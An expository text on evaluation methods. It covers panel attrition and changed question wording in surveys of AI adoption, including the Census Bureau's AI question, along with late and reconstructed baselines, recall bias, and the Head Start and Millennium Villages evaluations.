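If the people who drop out of a panel differ from those who stay, the results can show a change that didn't happen. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes yearly interviews with staff of Chinese science museums from 2023 to 2026. The first round had 23 participants, and the later rounds had 22, 21 and 19. In 2023, public opposition to AI in exhibits came up throughout the interviews. By 2025 it no longer dominated, and participants mostly discussed where in a museum AI belonged and who should check its output.

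By then four members had left the panel, including its only two collection researchers. One of those two had strongly resisted AI, asking who would be accountable for every sentence it wrote on a label. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that the two researchers' departures may have contributed to the apparent decline in resistance. They do not describe the other three people who left as strong opponents. Three of the four left for jobs outside the field and the fourth for family reasons, so disagreement about AI does not seem to have driven them out of the study.

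The four people who left the panel could not explain the whole shift. Even if all four would still have opposed AI in 2026, they made up only 17% of the original panel. The interviews also show people changing their minds. One museum director said in 2023 that museums should not use AI at all and took much the same view in 2024, but in 2025 called its contribution to some kinds of exhibit "undeniable".

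Meng and colleagues charted each participant's views year by year to separate reversals in those views from the effects of drop-out. An evaluator could go further and use only the 19 participants who took part in every round, comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones. This keeps the group the same across rounds, but the result then describes only people who stayed in the profession and kept agreeing to interviews.

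### Two rounds of a Copilot survey

Researchers who cannot survey the same people in each round may end up comparing different groups. In May 2024 a large German research organisation gave 550 employees licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into office software. Schmidt, Petzolt and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Knowledge Work*, compared two survey rounds of these employees, one answered by 106 people in November and December 2024 and the other by 90 in March and April 2025. Few people answered both times, so the researchers treated the rounds as separate cross-sections.

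Scientists' average rating of Copilot's usefulness, on a scale from −3 to +3, rose from 0.42 to 1.09, a statistically significant increase. Administrators' average rose from 0.94 to 1.35, but that increase was not statistically significant. Scientists' share of respondents fell from 62% in the first round to 57% in the second, and because they gave lower ratings than administrators, that shift alone would raise the overall average. The overall average rose from 0.62 to 1.20 and would have reached 1.19 if the proportions had not changed, so the shift made almost no difference.

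This adjustment works only for characteristics that the researchers recorded, and enthusiasm for Copilot may have affected who replied. If 15 of the 66 scientists in the first round had given ratings averaging about −1.9 and then stopped answering, and the other 51 had repeated their answers exactly, the second-round average would have been 1.09, matching the real figure. The real respondents were mostly different people in each round, so this did not happen, but a milder tendency for satisfied users to answer the later round could account for part of the rise.

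Schmidt and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of learning and growing routine, but acknowledge that the different mix of participants may explain some of it. Copilot also received eight documented updates during the survey period, and respondents may have changed what they counted as "useful". Each participant had a pseudonymous code that would have let the researchers follow individuals, but matching works only when enough of the same people reply.

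### When answering a survey changes behaviour

A panel study can also change how its participants behave. In *Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates*, Zwane and colleagues (2011) ran five field experiments in which they randomly chose who would answer a survey about health or household finances. They then measured the use of a related product without relying on self-reports. In the three health experiments, answering a survey made people more likely to use water treatment products or take up medical insurance. In the two small-loan experiments, it had no detectable effect on borrowing.

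Frequent questions about diarrhoea also biased an estimate of the benefits of cleaner source water. The questions may have prompted families to treat their water at home, which would leave less illness for a cleaner source to prevent.

In 1949, the American psychologist Solomon proposed a way to detect the effects of a first measurement. His four-group design randomly assigns who receives that measurement and who receives the intervention. Suppose a company offers a course on an AI tool and uses software logs to count the days on which staff use the tool, so it can measure everyone's use without asking them. The figures are invented.

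| Group | Survey beforehand | Course | Days of use a month at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 12 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 7 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 9 |
| 4 | No | No | 6 |

The course adds three days among staff who skipped the survey (9 − 6) and five among those who answered it first (12 − 7). The survey alone adds one day (7 − 6). The extra two days appear only when someone gets both, perhaps because the questions made people think about what they wanted to learn from the course.

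A randomised experiment with a baseline survey normally has only the first two groups. It would correctly estimate a five-day effect for people who had answered the survey, but a company that offered the course without a survey should expect an effect of three days. A before-after comparison would be less accurate. If the logs showed five days of use before anything began, group 1's use rose by seven days. Three of those days come from the course, one from the survey and two from the combination, and one would have happened anyway.

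The four-group design needs many people to measure the combined effect precisely. With the same total number of participants, the estimate has four times the variance of a simple comparison between two groups, because it combines four averages, each from a group half the size. Evaluators could avoid the problem more cheaply by taking the baseline from existing records. In a long-running panel, they can also add new members and compare their answers with those of existing members in the same round. A gap between them might come from earlier interviews or from drop-out, so it is a warning sign but does not identify the cause.

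Meng and colleagues could not make either comparison in the museum study. They recognise that annual interviews may have led participants to pay more attention to AI, or to rehearse a neat story of their progress. The interviewer used the same question guide every year and did not send it out beforehand. These precautions reduce the risk but do not show how large any effect was.

### The Census Bureau's new question about AI

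The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey has been the main source on American firms' use of AI for several years. According to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million firms each year and divides it into six groups. It contacts a different group every two weeks, returning to each group every 12 weeks until a new sample replaces the old one. Consecutive results therefore come from different firms, while results 12 weeks apart usually come from the same group.

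From September 2023, the Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (2024), Bonney, Breaux and colleagues reported that the share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. It had reached 10% by September 2025. In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, and Goldschlag reports that the first share under the new wording was 17.3%. The share reached 22% after about eight months of the new question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026).

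| Date | What the Bureau asked about | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | 10% |
| November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| July 2026 | Any business function | 22% |

Joining these figures into one line makes AI use appear to rise almost sixfold, by 18.3 percentage points. Of that rise, 6.3 points were recorded with the old question and 4.7 with the new one. The other 7.3 points, or 40% of the total, appear between the last reading with the old question and the first with the new one.

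Some of those 7.3 points could reflect real growth. The Bureau collected no data from 6 October to 16 November 2025 because of a government shutdown, so the last round of the old series ended about eight weeks before the first round of the new one ended. In *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, Poleg fits a trend of 4.4 points a year to the last part of the old series. At that rate, adoption would rise about 0.7 points in eight weeks.

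Firms' plans give a slightly higher estimate. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), about 10% of firms were using AI in the last readings from the old question, and about 14% expected to use it within six months. Steady growth from 10% to 14% would add about 1.2 points in eight weeks. Goldschlag found that such expectations had predicted later use well. On either estimate, more than 6 points of the 7.3-point jump come from the new question. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) likewise attributes the jump to firms reporting AI use in functions such as marketing and finance, which the earlier question had missed.

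A newly drawn sample did not cause the jump, because the Bureau drew the sample in use at the time in July 2025 and kept it until 26 July 2026. The effect of a new sample is harder to rule out earlier in the series, where Poleg's fitted trend steepens around 25 August 2024, less than two weeks after the Bureau replaced its sample. This may be a coincidence, since a new sample would normally shift the level without changing the slope, and Goldschlag dates the faster growth to early 2025. Poleg treats the August date as exploratory because he estimated it from the data.

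### How an overlap would link the two series

The Bureau could have measured the effect of the wording by using both questions for a while. The cleanest way would be to ask each firm one of the two at random, since a firm that sees both may adjust its second answer to fit its first. About 200,000 firms receive the survey each fortnight. If 10% of them reply, splitting the firms in half for a single round would be enough to measure the gap between answers to the two questions to within about one percentage point, before allowing for the survey's weights.

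Even then, extending the new series back to 2023 would require an assumption. Suppose an overlap in November 2025 had given 10.7% on the old question and 17.3% on the new one. The new figure is 6.6 points higher, or 1.62 times as high. Adding 6.6 points to the 3.7% from September 2023 gives 10.3%, while multiplying by 1.62 gives 6.0%. The first method assumes that the share of firms using AI only outside production stayed constant, and the second assumes that it grew at the same rate as use in production. We can't tell from one month of overlap which is closer to the truth, though a second overlap in 2023 could have shown this.

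The Bureau does not seem to have run an overlap between the old and new wording. Its published methodology does not mention one, and the St. Louis Fed describes the new wording as a replacement. The Bureau did add a longer set of AI questions from November 2025 to February 2026, which asked firms using AI about particular functions, including production. At first sight, these questions offer a rough link to the old series.

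The figures do not fit, however. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of AI-using firms), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production was among the least common, so at most 41% of the 18% of firms that used AI, or about 7% of all firms, can have used it in production. Yet 10% had said yes to the old question in September. Many firms must have understood "producing goods or services" more broadly than the production function on the later list. For instance, a consultancy that uses AI to draft reports for clients might reasonably say yes to the old question but not select production on the later list.

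Using a ratio from other countries to link two survey questions works even less well. In European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose averages about five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed calculates that, on the European pattern, the 10% of American firms using AI in production in October 2025 would imply about 45% using it for any purpose. The new American question gave 17%. European firms see a list of eight specific technologies, which may remind them of uses that a single general question misses.

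Answers also differ between questions within the American survey. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that from November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Some managers evidently do not count their staff's chatbot use as use by the business. The 18% also rises to 32% when larger employers are given more weight. Comparing that 32% with the 3.7% from 2023 would be affected by the change in weighting as well as the change in wording.

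Even a careful reader could mistake the two series for one continuous series. Bonney and colleagues' summary reports that the Bureau adopted new wording in November 2025, but the note under its charts still defines current use with the old phrase, AI "in producing goods or services".

### What the new series can show so far

The rise from 17.3% to 22% comes from one question and one annual sample, so it is better evidence of growth than any comparison that spans the change. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), use increased between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller firms. The overall share stayed between 17% and 20% in that period, so much of the rise to 22% is recent.

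Low response rates, which Goldschlag puts at about 10 to 15%, leave some doubt about the size of the change. Suppose the share of firms using AI stays at 18%, and at first 10% of both users and non-users reply. If the reply rate among users then rises to 12%, perhaps because they find the questions more relevant, the survey will show nearly 21% of firms using AI. The Bureau adjusts its weights for state, industry and size, but that would not correct for different reply rates among users and non-users of the same size in the same industry. Nothing suggests that users became more likely to reply, but a shift of two percentage points in one group's response rate would be hard to notice.

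The Bureau now plans to change the questionnaire again by moving three AI questions into the regular survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026). The questions cover generative AI, effects on total staff and effects on new staff, and only firms that report using AI would see them. Any later change to the main AI question would therefore change which firms answer the other three, even if the wording of those three questions stayed the same.

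Even if every question stays fixed, answers may not be comparable between rounds. Goldschlag points out that respondents' idea of what counts as AI can change as the technology does, and that workers may not notice AI inside the software they already use. The Foundation for American Innovation considers consistent definitions arguably the most important reason to collect such data through government surveys. But its proposed introduction to the questions names products such as ChatGPT and Claude, and it expects the text may need updating as new ones appear. People who maintain tests of AI systems also have to choose between keeping questions fixed and correcting or replacing them. For a survey, running the old and new wording side by side at each update would at least show how much of the next change in results came from the wording.

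## What a late first measurement does to the estimate

The Census Bureau added questions about AI to its Business Trends and Outlook Survey in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT became public. Even if the survey had kept the same wording and the same firms since then, its first reading would include whatever ChatGPT had already changed. This is a late baseline, a first measurement taken after the intervention has begun to have an effect. Subtracting it from a later measurement removes the starting level, but also the part of the effect that had already occurred.

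Suppose an intervention begins at time 0, the late baseline comes at time s and the follow-up at time T. Write θ(t) for the effect at time t, and C(t) for what the group would have averaged without the intervention. The group's measured change is

[C(T) + θ(T)] − [C(s) + θ(s)]

Under parallel trends, the comparison group changes by C(T) − C(s). Subtracting that gives the difference-in-differences estimate:

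estimate = θ(T) − θ(s)

The estimate is the whole effect if the first measurement is a true baseline, since θ(s) is then zero, but only the growth in the effect between the two measurements if the first is taken late.

Suppose a reading programme raises pupils' scores by 0.25 standard deviations over a nine-month school year, with the effect growing evenly. If pupils sit the first test three months late, the effect has already reached 0.083. Difference-in-differences gives 0.25 − 0.083, or 0.167, and misses a third of the effect. ANCOVA subtracts only part of the baseline gap between the groups, so it misses less. If the slope of follow-up scores on baseline scores is 0.7, ANCOVA gives 0.25 − 0.7 × 0.083, or about 0.19. In a randomised experiment, comparing the follow-up scores alone would give 0.25 on average.

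### Effects that arrive early or fade

How much of an effect a late baseline misses depends on how the effect develops, which the evaluator usually doesn't know. In the table, the first test again comes at three months and the follow-up at nine. All figures are in standard deviations.

| How the effect develops | Effect at three months | Effect at nine months | Difference-in-differences | ANCOVA, slope 0.7 |
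|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows with the square of time | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Grows evenly | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Complete within three months | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Early harm that fades | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Early benefit that fades | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

If the effect is complete within three months, before the first measurement, difference-in-differences gives an estimate of zero. An evaluator could easily conclude that the programme had failed, even though it had worked faster than expected.

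A late baseline can also reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose the new course confuses teachers and pupils at first, so that scores are 0.10 lower at the three-month baseline, and the confusion has passed by the end of the year. The course then seems to raise scores by 0.10, although pupils have only recovered from the drop it caused. Even if the course still lowered scores by 0.02 at nine months, difference-in-differences would show a benefit of 0.08.

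### Why school pretests come late

Peter Schochet examined this problem in *The Late Pretest Problem in Randomized Control Trials of Education Interventions*, published as a government report in 2008 and as a journal article in 2010. He gives practical reasons why researchers often first test pupils weeks or months into the school year. Schools want their classes to settle into a routine before testing begins. Researchers also wait until parents have returned most of the consent forms. To save money, researchers may employ only a few testing teams, who have to travel between distant schools. Meanwhile, the programme has often begun on time, because teachers trained for it over the summer.

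One of his examples is a large trial of Head Start, the American federal preschool programme for children from poor families. *Head Start Impact Study* (Puma, Bell and colleagues, 2005) describes how 378 centres allocated places by lottery in mid-2002 among 4,667 applicants aged three and four. The first tests ran from October to December, with most children tested by mid-November. The follow-up was in spring 2003.

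Testing before the lottery would have avoided the problem, but Puma and colleagues considered it infeasible. Trained assessors had to sit with each child for 35 to 45 minutes, and many of the children tested would have been ineligible. Centres also had to tell families quickly whether their child had a place, and testing first would have delayed the lottery.

A measurement is late only for characteristics that the intervention could already have affected, so some of the information collected that autumn was still as good as a true baseline. For instance, whether a mother had first given birth as a teenager could not depend on a lottery held years later, but her income or living arrangements could, in theory, have changed once her child had a preschool place.

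The two groups may also take the first test at different times. In an evaluation of Early Reading First, another American preschool programme, Schochet notes that the comparison sites gave the test about a month later on average. Schools that have been refused a programme can be harder to schedule. Children's scores rise with age anyway, so the delay raises the comparison group's baseline and makes its later progress look smaller.

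Suppose scores rise by 0.08 standard deviations a month without any programme. Taking the comparison group's first measurement a month late then adds 0.08 to the difference-in-differences estimate. In the example of even growth, this would raise the estimate from 0.167 to 0.247, which almost exactly matches the true effect, but only by coincidence. The same delay would make a programme with no effect appear to raise scores by 0.08.

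Schochet's model combines both problems in one quantity, the expected gap between the groups at the first test. Random assignment makes this gap zero if the test is a true baseline. An early benefit from the treatment makes it positive, and testing the comparison group later than the treatment group lowers it.

### When a late pretest is better than none

In a randomised experiment, the evaluator can always discard the late test and compare follow-up scores alone. That estimate is unbiased but less precise. Schochet weighs the two considerations by the mean square error, which measures how far an estimate tends to fall from the truth:

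mean square error = variance + bias²

The school experiment mentioned earlier needs about 44 schools with a true pretest, or about 86 without one, to detect an effect of 0.25. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect, 0.25 has to be about 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error with 44 schools and a true pretest is 0.089. Without a pretest, the same 44 schools would give a standard error of 0.125, because the variance nearly doubles. McKenzie's formula gives about the same increase for a correlation of 0.7, so the slope in the example fits these figures. The table assumes that the 44 schools test their pupils three months late and that the effect grows evenly. Its last column gives the root mean square error.

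| Estimate from 44 schools | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up only | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Difference-in-differences with late pretest | −0.083 | 0.097 | 0.128 |
| ANCOVA with late pretest | −0.058 | 0.089 | 0.107 |

ANCOVA with the late pretest is the most accurate of the three, despite its bias. Difference-in-differences is slightly less accurate here than using the follow-up alone. In Schochet's own analysis, which uses values typical of test scores in American preschools and elementary schools, both methods usually do better than the follow-up alone, and ANCOVA usually has less bias and less variance than difference-in-differences. He finds that this holds even when a fairly large share of the effect has already occurred by the first test.

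A short calculation shows roughly how large that share can be. Let V be the variance of the estimate from follow-up scores alone. If scores vary equally at both dates, the slope equals the correlation ρ, and ANCOVA reduces the variance by ρ²V. The late pretest adds a squared bias of ρ²θ(s)². The ρ² appears on both sides and cancels, so adjusting for the late pretest improves accuracy as long as

θ(s)² < V

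A late pretest is worth using only if the effect that has already appeared when pupils sit it is smaller than the standard error of the unadjusted estimate. With 44 schools that standard error is 0.125, so the pretest is worth using if less than half of the eventual effect of 0.25 has appeared by then.

The advice fails if the effect is complete within three months, because θ(s) is then 0.25, twice the limit, and the evaluator should ignore the pretest. The 2010 version restricts the conclusion to effects that don't grow very quickly early in the school year. A larger trial also lowers the limit, because it reduces the variance but not the bias. If the effect grew evenly, the late pretest would stop improving accuracy at about 100 schools.

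### The cost in statistical power

An estimate can be more accurate than the alternative and still be too small to reach significance. In the example, 44 schools with a true pretest have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. With the late pretest, ANCOVA's average estimate falls from 0.25 to 0.19 and the chance of detecting the effect falls to about 57%, compared with about 52% with no pretest. To restore the 80% chance, the evaluator would need about 75 schools with the late pretest, nearly as many as the 86 needed with no pretest.

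Schochet likewise finds that the loss of power can be large even when the early effect is modest. He advises researchers who expect to test several months into the school year to recruit more schools from the start. His formula for the smallest detectable effect assumes that a programme with no effect at follow-up had none at the first test. If an early effect has faded by follow-up, using the late pretest will produce false positives more often than the nominal 5%.

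Scores from before the programme would remove the bias, but Schochet generally prefers the late pretest because older scores tend to predict the follow-up less well. He makes an exception where school records predict it about equally well, though in 2008 he considered it an open question whether they do. CADRE's *New IES report on cluster-randomized trials* summarises a comparison across five trials. Researchers would have needed nearly twice as many schools if they had used the published share of proficient pupils in each school instead of individual pretests. Individual pupils' earlier results are more promising. NCEE's *Using State Tests in Education Experiments* (2009), a methods guide from the US Department of Education's evaluation centre, recommends linking them to later scores whenever possible, because the savings from a smaller sample usually exceed the cost of linking. But three-year-olds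 entering Head Start had no state test results to link.

### How the Head Start study used its late tests

Puma and colleagues had to decide whether to adjust for the autumn scores. The two groups may already have differed to an important extent on as many as 10 of 27 autumn measures among the three-year-olds, and as many as 12 among the four-year-olds. Adjusting for these gaps would improve the estimate if they came from an unlucky draw, a flaw in the lottery or a difference in who took part, but if Head Start itself had caused them, it would deny the programme "full credit" for its early results.

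The autumn data can't show which explanation is right. Assessors reached 85% of the children offered a place but only 72% of the others, which gave some reason to suspect differences in who took part.

Puma and colleagues therefore required 90% assurance that any early effect on a late baseline measure was no larger than 0.2 standard deviations. A noisy measure would usually pass an ordinary significance test, because that test assumes no early effect unless the data show one. If a measure passed their test, they preferred the estimate that adjusted for it; otherwise, they preferred the estimate that left it out. A measure could fail because it was too imprecise, so failing did not prove that Head Start had already had an effect.

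Reversing the burden of proof was sensible, but 0.2 seems a generous limit. With 1,530 and 1,029 three-year-olds in the two groups, the standard error of an unadjusted comparison would be about 0.04, and somewhat more after allowing for missing children and the way the study chose its sample. By the rule derived above, an early effect of 0.1 would be too large for the adjustment to improve accuracy, yet it could easily pass the test. It would also be a substantial part of the results, since the Administration for Children and Families' *Head Start Impact Study* summary describes the first-year effects as small to moderate, and Puma and colleagues call anything below 0.2 small. However, adjusting can correct for some of the difference in who took part, and the rule doesn't account for that benefit.

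Puma and colleagues published estimates with and without the autumn scores and found much the same overall pattern in both.

### Why this does not help without random assignment

In a randomised experiment, evaluators can use a late baseline to make the estimate more precise, or leave it out. An evaluator with only one group needs the late baseline to estimate the effect at all.

The help-desk example shows how misleading the late baseline can be in that case. The 16 agents' average fell from 38 minutes in May to 33 in June, 30 in July and 27 in August, while the assistant's effect grew from three minutes in June to five in August.

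Suppose the company only began timing tickets in June. By August the average has fallen by six minutes. This is close to the true effect of five only because two errors nearly cancel. The estimate leaves out the three minutes that the assistant saved immediately, and it includes four minutes of learning that would have happened anyway. An interrupted time series would not help, because the immediate drop came before the first measurement and the averages of 33, 30 and 27 lie on a straight line.

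A comparison group that nobody chose at random solves only part of this. Say a second desk without the assistant averaged 45 minutes in May and improved by two minutes a month, reaching 43 in June and 39 in August. An evaluator with data from June onwards could produce two estimates:

- Follow-up only: 27 − 39 = −12 minutes
- Difference-in-differences: (27 − 33) − (39 − 43) = −2 minutes

The first estimate is too large because the assistant's desk was already seven minutes faster in May, and the second is too small because it leaves out the effect that had already appeared by June. Of the ten-minute gap in June, seven minutes are the old difference and three are the effect, but it is impossible to separate the two using only data from June onwards. Random assignment would have made the old difference zero on average, which is why Schochet's evaluators can still use the follow-up alone.

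A larger sample would not remove the bias from a late first measurement either. In Schochet's problem, the late pretest is worth including because it reduces variance, which limits an experiment with 44 schools. A software company with millions of users has hardly any variance to reduce, so nearly all the error in its estimate is bias.

### Three degrees of lateness

If the baseline is taken while the effect is still growing, the estimate captures the growth after that point. If the effect only moves in one direction, difference-in-differences gives the right sign and a lower bound on the size. More measurements after the late baseline show how fast the effect is growing now, but not how it began. Scores that pull ahead by another 0.083 every three months are equally consistent with an effect that started from zero and one that began with a jump of 0.2 in the first week. Schochet suggests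 that some studies should test pupils at several points in the year, so that later researchers know which pattern to expect. In a randomised experiment, those tests would show the whole effect, because the groups started level.

If the first measurement comes after the effect has levelled off, difference-in-differences gives an estimate of zero, whatever the size of the effect. Further follow-ups extend the flat line, which looks like stronger evidence that nothing happened. In a randomised experiment, comparing the two groups with each other would still show the full effect, as long as the comparison group has gone without the intervention. If people chose for themselves whether to use it, the evaluator has to work out how much of the steady gap between users and non-users was there before. The Danish chatbot users earned more than their colleagues, and only tax records from before ChatGPT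 showed that this gap was already there. People who have not yet started using a tool can still provide a true baseline, although late adopters may respond to it differently from early ones.

Once no untreated group remains, evaluators can't even compare treated and untreated groups at follow-up. The Head Start study came close to losing its untreated group after one year, because three-year-olds who had lost the lottery could apply again for 2003–04. From then on, the two groups could differ in when they had entered Head Start rather than whether they had. Evaluators can sometimes create a new untreated group by withdrawing the intervention at random, but they may then face the same difficulties METR had in its second study.

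How soon the untreated group disappears depends on how fast the intervention spreads, and the effect may have barely begun when it does. A company that switches on a feature for all its users at once has no untreated users from the first day. Facebook spread gradually, so researchers had a series of colleges still without it, but a survey that began in 2007 would have found none, however many students took part.

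## Rebuilding a baseline that was never taken

The company that began timing tickets only in June can still try to work out its May average. Its chat software may have stored when each conversation opened and closed. The agents and their supervisor may remember how long a ticket used to take, and an industry survey may have covered similar support desks that spring. A reconstructed baseline is an estimate made afterwards from such sources.

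Michael Bamberger set out the main methods for rebuilding a baseline in a 2010 note for the World Bank. According to a summary by BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, he wrote it because many projects never collect baseline data. One reason is that new projects often design their own monitoring systems and start them late. Established programmes can more often use existing systems, although these may not record what an evaluator needs.

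### Old records and people who were there

Existing surveys are the most attractive source because their data were collected before the intervention. Their main weakness is that they seldom include enough of the relevant people. The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), which interview households in many poorer countries roughly every five years, visit only 20 to 30 households in each sampled area. The published location of each area is also shifted by up to 5 km to protect privacy. An evaluator can use these surveys to follow a region, but can learn little from them about a single village.

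Administrative records can be much more detailed. However, an organisation records only what it needs to know about the people it deals with. A clinic's register counts the malaria patients who came to the clinic. If a project abolishes the clinic's fees, more patients will come, and recorded malaria may rise while actual malaria falls. A project's own enrolment forms have a different problem. They describe people at the moment they joined, which for trainees is often just after their earnings have dipped. (Old scientific abstracts were an unusually good record because researchers could count the same words in them years later.)

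At follow-up, evaluators can ask people to recall what their situation was before the intervention. This method is cheap and applies to almost any outcome, but people may infer the past from the present instead of remembering it.

Key informants, such as a head teacher or a village chief, can describe a whole community and may know exactly when a road or a well was built. But each gives one person's impression, and a chief who wants the project to continue has a reason to make the past sound worse than it was. Bamberger also lists group interviews, in which people can correct one another, though one confident speaker can determine the group's answer.

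If the design has a comparison group, the evaluator needs a baseline for that group too, and should reconstruct it in the same way so that the errors cancel. The errors probably won't cancel if the evaluator uses clinic registers in the project villages and people's memories in the comparison villages.

### How well people remember

Researchers have tested recall in several ways, with mixed results. Francesca de Nicola and Xavier Giné compared what boat owners in coastal India remembered earning with administrative records of their earnings. The errors were larger for more distant periods, partly because the owners inferred their answers instead of remembering them. An owner who reports his usual monthly earnings may be about right on average, but he will miss an unusually bad month, so recall may hide a dip that an evaluator needs to know about.

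Kathleen Beegle, Calogero Carletto and Kristen Himelein reached a more favourable conclusion about farm data from three African countries. They compared farmers who answered questions about their harvest and use of inputs soon after the season with farmers who answered months later. The delay seemed to make little difference to the quality of the data. This test can detect errors that grow with time, but not errors farmers make from the start. It also covers only months, whereas a reconstructed baseline often has to reach back several years.

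Over longer periods, recall errors can be serious. In *Can we rely on retrospective data?*, Fuller (2023) describes a study he carried out with Simone Lombardini and Cecilia Poggi in rural Ethiopia. They asked women about their household assets and sources of income six years earlier, and compared the answers with the women's true situation at that time. The answers were much more closely related to the women's current situation than to their past one. If the researchers had relied on recall, they would have concluded that the programme they were evaluating had little or no effect.

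A simple model shows why. Let B be a household's true baseline and F its follow-up. Suppose people remember a value that lies a share λ of the way from the true baseline to the present:

recalled baseline = B + λ(F − B)

The change that the evaluator calculates is then

F − recalled baseline = (1 − λ)(F − B)

If λ is the same in both groups, the difference-in-differences estimate shrinks by the same factor. Suppose households in a programme gain three assets on average and other households gain one, so the true effect is two assets. If λ is 0.8, the recalled gains are 0.6 and 0.2, so the estimated effect is only 0.4, and interviewing more households would not correct this bias.

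Evaluators can ask people how much their lives have changed rather than asking for past levels. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes a test of this approach at the end of a full evaluation of an antipoverty programme in rural China. The evaluation had collected high-quality data throughout, so the researcher could compare recalled changes with measured ones. In the published article, *Can We Trust Shoestring Evaluations?* (2014), Martin Ravallion concluded that people's recollections were a weak and biased guide to how their consumption had changed, and that using them did not correct for the programme's focus on poorer villages.

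Recall is probably most reliable for memorable events that people can date, and over months rather than years. Most mothers can say when each of their children was born and whether the child is still alive, but few people can say how many chickens they owned six years ago.

### When people re-rate their earlier selves

For skills and attitudes, even a baseline taken on time can mislead. Suppose a woman rates her report writing at 7 out of 10 before a course. The course shows her how much she had been doing wrong, and afterwards she rates herself at 6. Asked then how good she was before the course, she says 4. Her score fell by one point from her original rating, but rose by two from her revised one.

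Psychologists call this a response shift. It is a kind of instrument change, because the woman's idea of what a 7 means has changed. The American psychologist George Howard and his colleagues encountered the problem in the 1970s, when they studied an Air Force workshop meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants' ratings suggested that they had become more dogmatic, but in interviews they explained that they had not realised beforehand how dogmatic they were.

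Howard therefore recommended asking people afterwards to rate how things were before, a method evaluators call a retrospective pretest. People then rate both periods with the same understanding of the scale. In some of his studies, changes measured this way agreed better with outside ratings than changes measured with an ordinary pretest did.

But people may also lower their earlier rating because they want the course to have been worthwhile. Michael Conway and Michael Ross tested this in 1984 by randomly assigning students to a study-skills course or a waiting list. Afterward, students who had taken the course remembered their original skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. Those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The course had not improved students' grades, so it is hard to argue that those who took it had simply come to understand their skills better.

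Both explanations predict that people will rate their earlier selves lower after a course, so telling which is right requires an outside measure. If markers who do not know who wrote a report, or when, also score the woman's earlier reports at about 4, her second judgement was the better one.

Even an accurate retrospective pretest gives only a baseline, which is how good participants were before the course. Some evaluators instead ask participants to estimate the counterfactual, which is how good they would be today if they had not taken it. The woman might say 5, because she would have picked up a few things at work anyway. That would lower her estimate of the course's effect from two points to one.

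Researchers can check the answers to both questions by choosing at random who takes the course. Suppose markers give the average report a 4 at the start, and later a 6 among people who took the course and a 5 among those who did not. The course's effect is one point. People who took the course and remember their baseline as 4 are right, but subtracting 4 from 6 gives an effect of two points. People who estimate that they would have scored 5 without the course give the correct comparison. Researchers need the markers' scores for this check because only the people who took the course have changed how they understand the scale, so comparing the two groups' self-ratings would be misleading even in a randomised experiment.

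### The first claims for the Millennium Villages

The best-known dispute about a missing baseline concerns the Millennium Villages Project, led by the Columbia University economist Jeffrey Sachs. The project began in Sauri, Kenya, in 2004 and spread to 14 groups of villages across Africa. It provided fertiliser, bednets, schools, clinics, roads and other aid to show that very poor villages could escape extreme poverty within five years. The project was later extended to ten years. It cost about $150 per villager a year, roughly a villager's annual income.

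The project surveyed its own villages at the start but no others. In June 2010 it published results from five sites, comparing each site with itself three years earlier. The project warned that these results were provisional but still described 18 changes as "impacts", including a fourfold rise in the share of households in Sauri with a mobile phone.

*When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?* (Clemens and Demombynes, 2010) used existing DHS data to measure changes around three of the sites. In Sauri, phone ownership rose from 10% of households in 2005 to 40% in 2008, a rise of 30 points. In rural parts of the surrounding province, Nyanza, it rose from 4% in 2003 to 53% in 2008. The DHS had no 2005 figure for Nyanza, so the paper assumed steady growth, which gives about 24% for that year and a rise of 29 points by 2008. The estimated effect on phone ownership in Sauri is therefore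 about zero.

The assumption of steady growth favored the project, because new technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly. If phone ownership in Nyanza had grown by the same percentage every year, it would have been about 11% in 2005 and would have risen by 42 points in the next three years. Sauri would then have fallen 12 points behind.

Other indicators told a different story. All the figures in the table are percentage points, for 2005 to 2008:

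| Outcome in Sauri | Change in Sauri | Change in rural Nyanza | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households with a mobile phone | +30 | +29 | 0 |
| Children vaccinated against measles | +31 | +19 | +12 |
| Births with a skilled attendant | −5 | +7 | −12 |
| Young children sleeping under treated bednets | +52 | +31 | +21 |
| Children under two who are stunted | −24 | −2 | −22 |

*The New Transparency in Development Economics* (Clemens and Demombynes, 2013), a later account of the dispute, put the average effect across all sites and indicators at roughly half of what the project had claimed. Clemens and Demombynes did not consider their own estimates rigorous either, because the project had chosen its sites partly for local political support and community involvement, and such villages might have improved faster than their neighbours anyway.

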